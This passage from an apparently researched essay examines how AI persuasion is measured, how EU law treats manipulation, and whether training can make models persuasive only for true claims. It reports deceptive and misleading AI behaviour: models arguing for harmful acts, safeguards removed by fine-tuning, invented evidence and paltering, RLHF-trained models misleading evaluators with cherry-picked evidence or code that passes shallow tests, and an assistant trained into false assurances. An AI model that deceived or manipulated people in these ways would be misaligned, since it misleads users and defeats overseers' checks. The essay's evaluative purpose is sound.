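All the models compared tried to persuade the user of harmless statements, but they differed on harmful ones. GPT-4o attempted to persuade on 59 of the 100 harmful statements, although it refused every time when asked directly for help with the same acts. Its safety training evidently did much more to stop it from helping with a crime than from persuading someone else to commit one. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused.

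Fine-tuning easily removed these refusals. After fine-tuning on data designed to break its safeguards, GPT-4o attempted persuasion at least 93% of the time in each of five kinds of harmful topic. A low APE score therefore describes how a model behaves with its safeguards intact, and is weak evidence of what an attacker could get it to do.

The follow-up in February 2026 found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one. It still tried 75% of the time after two lines were removed from the prompt, one telling it to persuade as if its life depended on it and the other describing the exercise as research. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) had reported that the rate fell by more than 50 points in a version of Gemini 2.5 released after Google learned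 of the problem. How often a model attempts harmful persuasion can evidently change a lot between releases, so developers need to test each one.

APE includes both true statements and conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for the conspiracy theories 15–20% of the time, whereas earlier models almost never refused. These refusals may not show a preference for the truth, because conspiracy theories are more harmful than facts such as "Light travels faster than sound", as well as less likely to be true. Adding harmless falsehoods, such as "Sound travels faster than light", would help show whether a model refuses because a claim is false or because it is harmful.

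### When one model persuades another

The simulated user in APE only gives the persuader something to answer. Other tests score whether a simulated listener changes its answer. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, start with a fact, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and ask the persuader to make the listener say Paris. They define the persuader's success rate as

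P(M_p) = E[ 1( M_r(M_p(s, r, o\*), s, r) = o\* ) ].

Here, s is the subject (Roth), r is the relation (worked in) and o\* is the false answer (Paris). The persuader M_p uses these three to write a message, and the listener M_r reads it and answers the question. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the answer is o\* and 0 otherwise, and E averages over all the facts. If the listener gives the false answer to 40 of 100 questions, the success rate is 40%.

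This is s_F, the success rate for false claims, with a model as the listener. The test doesn't measure s_T, the rate for true claims, so it can't be used to calculate a truth advantage. The formula also doesn't subtract cases where the listener would have said Paris anyway.

When Ju and colleagues let four models choose their own tactics, even the best persuader had trouble succeeding more than 50% of the time. Success rates fell when the researchers reworded the question. They interpreted the drop as a weakness in the persuaders' arguments, but some listeners may have been repeating the message they had just read.

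*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) does compare persuasion toward true and false answers, using dialogues that try either to correct a model's answer or to mislead the model. It measures how gullible or stubborn the model is as a listener, which matters if users argue with it, but not how well the model persuades people.

Simulated listeners save a lot of time. APE takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model, whereas Google recruited more than 10,000 people. Simulations can also cover subjects that would be dangerous to test on volunteers. But a score that is quick to compute can become a training target. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on games that rewarded it only for persuading the other player. The model was supposed to choose from the evidence it was given, but training greatly increased its use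 of false information and misrepresentation, especially against players who were hard to persuade.

There is good reason to doubt that simulated listeners react as people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models playing the poster saw the replies one at a time and were right 54% to 59% of the time, while chance would give 50%. New content made a reply more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models, which preferred replies that reused the poster's own vocabulary.

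One person's change of mind is hard to predict, and another human might not predict it very well either. A simulated listener that misjudges single arguments could still rank persuaders correctly if its errors cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out if the listener preferred familiar vocabulary and some persuaders used more of it than others. Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another much more than with people, so getting the same result from a second simulated listener is weak evidence that the first one was right.

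### Why one score can mislead

The tests also rank models differently by persuasiveness. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation was 0.25. For the five most advanced models, which regulators care about most, it was 0.00.

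Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Refusals explain part of this difference. The model refused every game of MakeMeSay, so its score on that test doesn't measure its ability.

A model can also refuse to defend a false claim without saying so. In a version of Ju and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its messages corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. If the corrections never misled the listener, its overall success rate would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A regulator who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was bad at arguing for falsehoods, when it was one of the best. The model may have avoided defending the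 hardest claims, in which case 91% would overstate its ability, but the gap between 91% and the median is large.

Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that regulators ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do, and how it scored refusals. They also suggest testing models before their final safety training, as OpenAI has done, to measure ability separately from refusals.

### What European law would require someone to prove

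The EU AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Someone who wanted to show that a chatbot broke *Article 5*(1)(a) would have to establish that

1. it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones,
2. these have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
3. people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and
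4. that decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A practice is prohibited only if it meets all of the conditions, according to *Prohibited practices* from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Despite the word "purposefully", deception can count even if neither the provider nor the user meant to deceive, according to the Dutch law firm Holla.

The first condition is about method, and a transcript or system prompt might prove it. The second and third are about cause and effect, and comparison with a control group would be the strongest evidence for them. For the fourth, the European Commission's *Recital 29* mentions serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests.

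Causing a false belief isn't enough to violate the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, because the harm must be significant. If the supplement company's chatbot persuades someone to buy one useless bottle, the harm is probably too small. If it persuades someone to stop taking heart medicine, the harm could well be significant. The chatbot could also violate the ban without saying anything false, for example by using true statements to manipulate someone into a ruinous investment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban is meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which is a different aim from making sure their beliefs are true.

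A model's ability to manipulate people doesn't by itself breach Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models applies earlier. Developers of the most capable models who sign it commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a "systemic risk". They have to examine what a model might do, and a regulator doesn't have to wait until someone has been harmed. Akbulut and colleagues say that the code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release also need to examine the model's methods, because developers can reliably observe its behaviour at that stage, but not its outcomes.

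### What a test of truth-independence would add

The table compares the tests and the law by what they measure and whether they would reveal a truth advantage.

| Test or rule | What it looks for | Who the persuader tries to persuade | Compares true and false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Capability, if the model doesn't refuse | A model | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Propensity, capability and a stand-in for harm | People | No |
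| APE (Kowal and colleagues) | Propensity | A model, whose reaction doesn't count | Not separately from harm |
| Ju and colleagues | Capability, mixed with propensity | A model | False claims only |
| *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* | How easily the listener changes its answer | A model | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Method, effect and harm | People | No |

Suppose a study like Google's tests two models on equal numbers of true and false claims. Model A moves people 10 points towards a claim, whether it is true or false. Model B moves them 16 points towards true claims and 4 towards false ones. Both models average 10 points, although A moves people two and a half times as far towards false claims. If B's developer then halved its effect on true claims, B's average would fall to 6 points and it would look safer, but it would still be just as able to mislead people.

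Google's studies already include a control group, ratings before and after, and real decisions, which are most of what is needed to tell A from B. The developer would have to add claims that have known answers but that people are unsure about, and randomly assign the model to argue for or against each. Harmless claims would be enough, as long as the researchers corrected any false beliefs afterwards. Testing a version that rarely refuses would give s_T and s_F as measures of capability. Repeating the test on the release version would show how much the safeguards change each.

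Simulated listeners could help choose the claims, but the final measurement should use people. A model acting as the listener may accept a true claim because it learned the fact in training, or a false one because the message repeated the answer. Neither would happen in quite the same way with a human listener.

Such a test wouldn't measure harm, so it couldn't replace the last condition of Article 5 or APE's questions about terrorism and violence. It would let a developer set an alert threshold on s_F instead of on persuasion in general. A model could then become better at correcting people's mistakes without triggering an alert.

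## Whether persuasion can be separated from explanation and tutoring

An alert threshold on s_F, a model's success rate with false claims, is most useful if developers can lower s_F without also lowering s_T, its success rate with true ones. Otherwise, a model that can no longer talk students into mistakes may also be unable to talk them out of any. A short argument suggests that developers can't lower one without the other:

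1. Explaining something changes what people believe.
2. It does so through skills such as working out what the listener thinks, choosing evidence, putting it in a helpful order and answering objections.
3. The same skills work for a false claim.
4. So removing the skill of persuasion would also remove the skill of explanation.

A physics lesson can help a student test each step. In one of the puzzles that Jones and colleagues used, someone fires a bullet horizontally and, at the same moment, drops another from the same height. The question is whether the dropped bullet hits the ground first. Over flat ground, and ignoring air resistance, they land together, because falling from a height h takes √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the formula doesn't include forward speed. From 1.25 metres, both bullets take about half a second, although the fired one may land 200 metres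 away.

Suppose a student, Ana, thinks a dropped bullet lands before one fired horizontally from the same height. A tutor talks her out of this. Later, another tutor, instructed to argue for the wrong answer, tries to talk her back into it.

### Explaining and convincing

In Ana's case, the explanation has to change her belief, since the lesson fails unless she gives up her answer. Other explanations don't need to convince anyone. A history teacher can explain why medieval scholars thought a thrown object carries its own internal push without wanting the class to agree. A model that described positions without ever arguing for one could still give that history lesson, but it would be a poor tutor for Ana.

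Some AI tutoring is explicitly designed to persuade. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to "very effectively persuade students to rethink and correct their misconception". They borrowed parts of their design from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories.

In one trial, students from an introductory university physics course took a 30-question test, then spent up to 40 minutes discussing their wrong answers with a language model that had been told to persuade and had the correct answers in its prompt. A control group discussed historical figures in physics with the model instead. Both groups scored about 51% on the first test. On a second test of the same concepts, the tutored students averaged 73.2% and the control group 62.7%. A model told to persuade can evidently still teach. However, no group had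 a tutor told only to explain, so the trial can't show whether the instruction to persuade helped.

### How much a tutor has to know about the student

Both of Ana's tutors would do better if they knew she thinks forward speed holds a bullet up. But current models seem to rely less on this kind of knowledge than the argument assumes.

Six physics graduate students read all 822 of Weijers and colleagues' tutoring conversations and noticed that the model often failed to identify a student's particular misconception and gave a long general explanation instead. The tutored students still learned. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi, the prompt gave the tutoring model LearnLM the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so the model didn't have to diagnose the mistake from scratch.

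*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how far persuasion depends on finding out what someone thinks. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target starts without four of the nine facts about the proposals' effects. Learning two particular facts will make the target choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four will make it choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and hold back others, as the supplement company's chatbot did with its trials.

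The target in the first experiment was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. But when the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric and similar means without working out what they think and acting on it. Newer models may be better at asking the right questions.

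These results count against the second step as worded, but they don't make it easier to separate persuasion from explanation. The studies of information density suggest that models persuade mostly by supplying relevant information. If so, persuasion and tutoring both depend on knowing the subject and presenting it clearly, and a developer can't remove those abilities and still have a tutor. Removing a model's ability to work out what people think might not make it much less persuasive.

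### The same lesson for the wrong answer

The table compares how the two tutors might teach Ana.

| Step | Tutor arguing for the right answer | Tutor arguing for the wrong answer | What the wrong answer needs in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what she thinks | Asks why she chose her answer | Asks the same question | Nothing |
| Start from something familiar | A ball dropped on a smoothly moving train lands by your feet | An aeroplane has to keep moving forward to stay up | Nothing, since both statements are true |
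| Connect it to the bullets | Forward speed doesn't change how fast things fall | Forward speed holds the bullet up, as it does the aeroplane | A false principle, since a bullet has no wings |
| Answer an objection | The fired bullet goes further because it is faster, not because it falls for longer | The textbook formula applies only to slow objects | An invented exception |
| Deal with a check | Suggests flicking one coin off a table while dropping another, and listening for them to land | Warns her that coins are too slow to show the effect | A reason to distrust the check |

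The tutor arguing for the wrong answer can copy the form of every step, and can complete the first two without saying anything false. The extra work begins when the tutor has to connect a familiar fact to the wrong conclusion, and that becomes harder if Ana knows the formula or has two coins.

In the puzzle experiments, models used much the same tactics to defend right and wrong answers, but in different proportions. Jones and colleagues had another model label 14 features of each conversation. When the persuading models defended wrong answers, they used mathematics and general principles less often, and more often acknowledged the participant's view before disagreeing with it. Almost all of these conversations contained false statements, and 68% contained misleading ones. When the models defended right answers, 7% of conversations contained false statements and 5% contained misleading ones.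 Human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

The third step is therefore partly right. The skills named in the argument do help persuade people of false claims, but in physics they are rarely enough unless the persuader also makes things up.

### Misleading explanations

An earlier experiment measured how much more convincing a false verdict is when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their ratings. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's.

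Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the effect came from the verdict itself. People who scored well on a test of careful reasoning were no less susceptible. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

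Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This doesn't show that falsehoods are easier to explain, because honest explanations had less room to move participants if most already leaned towards the right answer. The quiz with Claude had the same problem. The researchers also selected the best explanations from a larger set, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-3's explanations would have done on average. At least one trivia item seems to have its labels reversed. Flight recorders are bright orange, but the item treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. This mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which come from the headlines.

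The quality of the reasoning made some difference. Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning they could be true even if the verdict was false. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones. Ana's lesson has a similar flaw in its comparison with an aeroplane, which she could reject without an experiment. But readers can't detect a false premise just by checking whether the conclusion follows from it. For example, if forward speed held bullets up, it would follow that a dropped bullet lands before a fired one.

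Unlike the people who read GPT-3's explanations, Ana could question her tutor. But in the puzzle experiments, conversation favoured true claims mainly when people were sure of their answer, and a student who asks a tutor for help is often unsure.

### Inducing beliefs through actions

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can make someone believe something without talking to them. The model controls a simple simulated world, and can move characters and objects between rooms and put objects into containers. Its goal might be for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room. To make that belief true, the model can put both of them there. To make it false, the model can let Liam see Ava enter, send him out, and then move her somewhere else.

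Six models each tried 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted the same set between them. All six models and the people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of creating a false belief were about a sixth of the odds of creating a true one. Slater and colleagues say this is likely because creating a false belief requires controlling what a character doesn't see. The tutor arguing for the wrong answer faces the same difficulty with Ana's coins.

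The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the best model, which succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks. Creating a false belief may be a harder version of the same task that a sufficiently capable model can also do. If so, any advantage for true beliefs that comes from this difficulty would shrink as models improve.

The benchmark also compared creating false beliefs with answering questions about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the false-belief tasks but created the required beliefs in only 34%. For GPT-5 the figures were 77% and 80%, but it often failed at the two abilities on different tasks. It answered at least one question wrongly in 102 tasks, and in 74 of those it still created the required beliefs. The two abilities may therefore be partly separate even in the stronger model.

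The characters believe whatever they see and go wherever the model sends them, so the benchmark doesn't measure persuasion in the usual sense. Ana might ask why the tutor wanted to keep her away from the coins.

### Whether new problems reveal understanding

Perhaps teaching differs from persuasion in its goal. A tutor wants Ana to understand why the bullets land together, while a persuader only needs her to agree that they do or don't. This is close to Socrates' distinction between knowledge and belief. Understanding should be detectable, because a student who understands can solve unfamiliar problems and notice mistakes in other people's reasoning. Education researchers use the term "transfer" for applying what one has learned to new cases. If transfer came only from good teaching, developers could reward a model for producing it in students instead of for getting them to agree.

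Several recent trials measure transfer. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. The 2,383 participants took a practice exam, then spent an hour with their assigned tutor or, in the control group, watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second exam with different questions, which neither kind of tutor had seen. People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27.

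Northcutt and colleagues found that AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent overall and on the mathematical questions, but they couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. One of the AI tutors matched the human tutors for about seven cents per session. A developer who removed its models' ability to explain would therefore lose something valuable.

In the LearnLM trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 worked through short maths units. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, they received either a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. They then retried the question and later moved on to a related topic.

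| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutoring beat a hint by 26 points on the repeated question, and LearnLM beat it by 28. On the next topic, their leads fell to 4.5 and 10 points. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors there is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. A student can get the repeated question right just by accepting what the tutor said, so a developer who measured only performance on that question would mostly be measuring persuasion.

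*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found more limited transfer. Participants whose tutor led them to the answer with questions scored 9 points higher on new questions about the practised material than those in the explanation-only conditions, but no higher on a challenge question. Explaining the right answer didn't help significantly more than just stating it. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, explanations made verdicts more convincing. Explanations may therefore do more to convince people than to help them learn, but this comparison is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks.

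The same trial shows why a transfer test needs a control group. Scores on one objective that the tutoring session didn't teach rose from 15% to 64%, and the rise was similar in every condition.

The evidence on AI tutoring in general is mixed. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that chatbot output could help or hinder students depending on the task. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes the evidence as still sparse for tools that teach the science curriculum in ordinary schools.

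### Where the transfer test fails

All of these tutors were trying to teach the truth. To find out whether a transfer test can distinguish teaching from convincing, researchers would also have to give it to students whose tutor had argued for something false.

The physics trial comes closest, because some of its explanations were wrong by accident. The graduate students judged that the model explained the key concept clearly in about 55% of conversations and inaccurately in 11%. Each question on the first test had a matching question on the second about the same concept, so the researchers could compare results after each kind of explanation. Students did about equally well whether the explanation was clear, incomplete or wrong.

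If that result is right, a student's success on a new problem is weak evidence of the quality of the preceding explanation. But 11% of 822 is only about 90 conversations, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The wrong explanations also weren't randomly assigned, and they may have been more common on some questions than on others. The model always knew the correct answer, so a student who received a bad explanation could still work backwards from a good answer. The researchers had also warned students that the model might get up to 40% of the questions wrong, which may have encouraged them to think for themselves. The result may not apply to Ana's second tutor, who would give her neither the right answer nor a warning.

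Coherent false theories are a harder problem. Suppose the second tutor teaches Ana that a moving object carries an "impetus" that holds it up until it runs out. She could use this to explain fluently how arrows, footballs and cannon shells move. An examiner who checked only whether she applied a principle consistently might conclude that she understood.

An examiner who marks Ana's answers against real physics can catch her mistake, but only by asking questions where her impetus theory and Newton's theory predict different results. Both predict that a harder throw sends a ball further, but they differ on where a ball lands if a runner drops it. Newton's theory predicts that the ball keeps moving forward with the runner. If Ana thinks a dropped object has no impetus, her theory predicts that it falls straight down and lands behind the runner. To choose questions like this, the examiner has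 to know which theory is true and where the other one goes wrong.

A false theory can give the right answers to a wide range of questions. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries, so their pupils could have passed a test on where the planets would be the following year. Teachers also use false pictures on purpose. A pupil who imagines electricity as water in a pipe can solve many new circuit problems, and the picture may be the best way to start.

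Subjects other than those like mathematics and physics have few new problems with known answers. Someone who has absorbed a conspiracy theory about the Kennedy assassination can explain new documents in its terms and point out gaps in the official account, and both look like signs of understanding. The transfer test is therefore most useful in subjects like mathematics and physics, where false claims are already hard to defend, and least useful where a persuader can find plenty of suggestive evidence for a falsehood.

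Asking students to find a mistake might catch some false beliefs that new problems miss. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations, which "silently" introduce incorrect concepts. The study assumes, probably rightly, that the convincing ones do more lasting harm. Showing Ana the aeroplane argument and asking what is wrong with it would test her understanding better. But someone who believes in impetus would also reject many bad arguments, and some good ones, so an examiner would have to include both good and bad arguments.

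A trial could randomly assign students to a tutor arguing for the right theory, a tutor arguing for a coherent false one, or an unrelated conversation. Students would then look for errors in worked solutions and answer new questions, including some on which the two theories agree and some on which they disagree. If both tutored groups applied their theory equally well, transfer to new questions would show how well a theory had been taught, but not whether it was true.

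### Removing a skill or restricting its use

Even if the first three steps were right, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Defending falsehoods could share many skills with teaching and also need one that teaching doesn't. Removing that skill could make a model worse at defending falsehoods and leave it almost as good at teaching.

Whether persuasion can be separated from explanation is a matter of degree. Suppose a model convinces students of 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Stopping it from inventing evidence lowers these rates to 78% and 35%, a drop of 2 points for true claims and 25 for false ones. Stopping it from asking students what they think instead lowers them to 60% and 42%, a drop of 20 points for true claims and 18 for false ones. The argument that persuasion and explanation are inseparable is right about a particular model only if every available change is more like the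 second, reducing persuasion toward true claims about as much as toward false ones.

In physics, the best skill to target would probably be the ability to invent facts, because models rarely defended a wrong answer without it. Targeting that skill would help less with the supplement company's chatbot, which misleads people by choosing among true facts. Tutors also have to choose among true facts, so removing that ability would make a model a worse tutor.

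Inventing plausible falsehoods also has honest uses in teaching. A teacher writing a multiple-choice exam needs wrong answers that look right, and a tutor can prepare for a lesson by imagining how a student might go wrong. Weijers and colleagues' materials include a prompt for a model to play a junior student and give "plausible and false" physics reasoning for a chosen option. A model that couldn't do this might be safer but would be less useful to people who write lessons.

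Developers can instead leave the skill in the model and restrict its use, but the difference between uses can be small. The physics tutor's prompt, for example, is a template with gaps for the question, the correct option, the student's choice and the student's reasoning. If someone entered a wrong option as the correct one, the rest of the template could stay the same, including the instructions to build on familiar ideas and invite questions. Nobody tried this in the trial, and the model might have noticed the mistake and argued for the right answer. But in the puzzle experiments, which worked in much the same way, the models usually defended whichever answer they were given.

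The experiments on questions like Ana's measure only what models do, so they can't show whether a model uses the same internal mechanisms to teach and to mislead. Two models could behave identically even if one used a single general skill for both and the other used separate skills. A developer might be able to remove a separate skill for misleading, but would have to control what people use a general skill for.

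The LearnLM trial used a strict version of that control. Human tutors read every message before the student saw it and could approve, edit or replace it. They accepted 74% of the model's 3,617 messages unchanged. Most of their edits concerned pace or tone, often because a student was losing patience with questions. When they reviewed the messages afterwards, they found five factual errors.

This worked well because the tutors knew the maths and had time to read everything, so they could have stopped a message arguing for a wrong answer, whatever the model was capable of. It would be much harder to check every message from a chatbot with millions of users, and some of their questions have answers that no supervisor knows. A truth constraint would instruct or train the model to persuade only with accurate claims, giving it part of the supervisor's job.

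## Attempts to make models persuasive only for true claims

Costello and colleagues tested a truth constraint in Study 3 of their work on conspiracy theories. They used the standard GPT-4o from Study 2, but removed its permission to invent evidence and told it to persuade as well as it could using only accurate arguments. Study 3 had 818 participants and otherwise used the same design.

The constraint did much more damage to the case for conspiracy theories than to the case against them.

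| | Study 2 (allowed to lie) | Study 3 (told to be accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, told to promote the theory | +11.9 points | +4.6 points |
| Change in belief, told to refute it | −12.9 points | −11.0 points |
| Conversations in which it promoted the theory as told | 97% | 85% |
| False claims when told to promote | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when told to refute | 4.5% | 4.0% |

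A claim counts as false here if the AI fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100. The percentages cover only claims that supported the model's assigned side. The truth advantage rose from about 1 point to about 6.

Different people took part in the two studies, and those in Study 3 were about eleven years younger on average. They don't seem to have been harder to persuade in general, since refuting a theory worked about as well on them. The researchers didn't preregister Study 3, although it repeated a design they had preregistered for Study 2.

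### Two reasons for the drop

When told to promote a theory, the constrained model failed to do so in 14.8% of conversations. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model had often started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Judging by the published averages, these conversations raised belief by about 7.8 points. So weaker arguments lowered the average effect from 11.9 points to 7.8, and the conversations in which the model didn't argue its side lowered it further to 4.6. Costello and colleagues say the constraint worked largely by making the model change sides, but by this arithmetic the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

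The distinction matters because a change in which side the model argues for is a change in propensity, which a different prompt might undo. Among conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, promoting a theory was 3.1 points less effective than refuting one (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). This truth advantage is small, and the interval barely excludes zero.

It isn't clear why the arguments got weaker. The number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 in Study 2 to about 12 in Study 3. Perhaps an invented fact can answer a listener's doubt more exactly than a real one, or perhaps the model hedged more when it had to be accurate.

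### Promoting false theories with true claims

The constrained model still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, and the few false claims it still made don't seem to explain this. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by 5.1 points. The rise also doesn't seem to come from theories that were true, since the same fact-checker rated 91% of the theories in the studies as false and only 2% as true.

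Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, and put true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. This evidence is limited because the study did not randomly assign accuracy, so the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence behind them.

The instruction covered each claim but not the overall impression. A stricter one could forbid the model to leave out any fact that would change the listener's mind. That would rule out paltering, but the model would need to know most of the relevant evidence and judge which parts matter. It would also have to drop its assigned side whenever the full evidence pointed the other way, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would almost never promote a false theory.

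### A model that argued for the other side

In Study 4, the prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any constraint had to come from their developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other three models.

| Model told to promote a theory | Conversations in which it did | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
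| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to raise people's belief in the theory, but it openly refused in about 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. It lowered belief by 14 points, so OpenAI had evidently not removed its skill of persuasion. This is the clearest example so far of the separation Gorgias had in mind between the skill and what governs its use.

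Most of the claims that Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made for the theories were false, so a constraint could prevent many of them. Making more false claims doesn't seem to have made these models more persuasive, since Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest of the three and had the largest effect. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.2's behaviour may not extend to harmless falsehoods. Conspiracy theories are a well-known category that a developer can train a model to avoid. Also, the slightly older GPT-5 never conceded when Jones and colleagues assigned it wrong answers to puzzles.

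### Training on approval

Ordinary training can make a model persuasive for false claims as well as true ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Training made evaluators more likely to approve the answers but barely changed how often the model was correct. When the model was wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted its answer 41% of the time before and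 65% after. This is a 24-point rise in s_F, compared with 18 points on the other task, programming. The trained models cherry-picked or made up supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens (a few hundred words) during training, although the stories averaged about 5,000. The model therefore usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward model was given none of the story. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training made the answers more accurate. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Their newer model also failed to reproduce the original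 pattern when they cut the stories again, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

In a reply, the original researchers said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because busy people can't check long documents either. The size of the original effect is therefore a poor guide to what normal training does. But the experiment is still informative about cases where the model can't find the answer and the judge can't check it, as with many questions people ask chatbots.

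Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that knew whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, or knew that this information was missing. The table shows how often the assistant told customers that the product had the feature, before and after it was trained to increase their immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
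|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A customer might initially think it equally likely that the product has the feature or lacks it. Before training, the assistant's assurance had a likelihood ratio of 7.4, so it should have made this customer 88% confident that the product has the feature. After training, the ratio was 1.4, and the customer should have been only 59% confident.

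The training changed what the assistant said much more than what it knew. Liang and colleagues compared its claims with the probabilities it gave when they asked it about the same features in multiple-choice form. They summarise the relationship with a "Bullshit Index",

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 1 if a model's assertions have nothing to do with its beliefs. It is near 0 for a reliable truth-teller, whose r is close to 1, and also for a reliable liar, whose r is close to −1. It therefore measures something like truth-independence by disposition, except that it uses the model's beliefs in place of the facts.

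### Rewarding a model for convincing people of the truth

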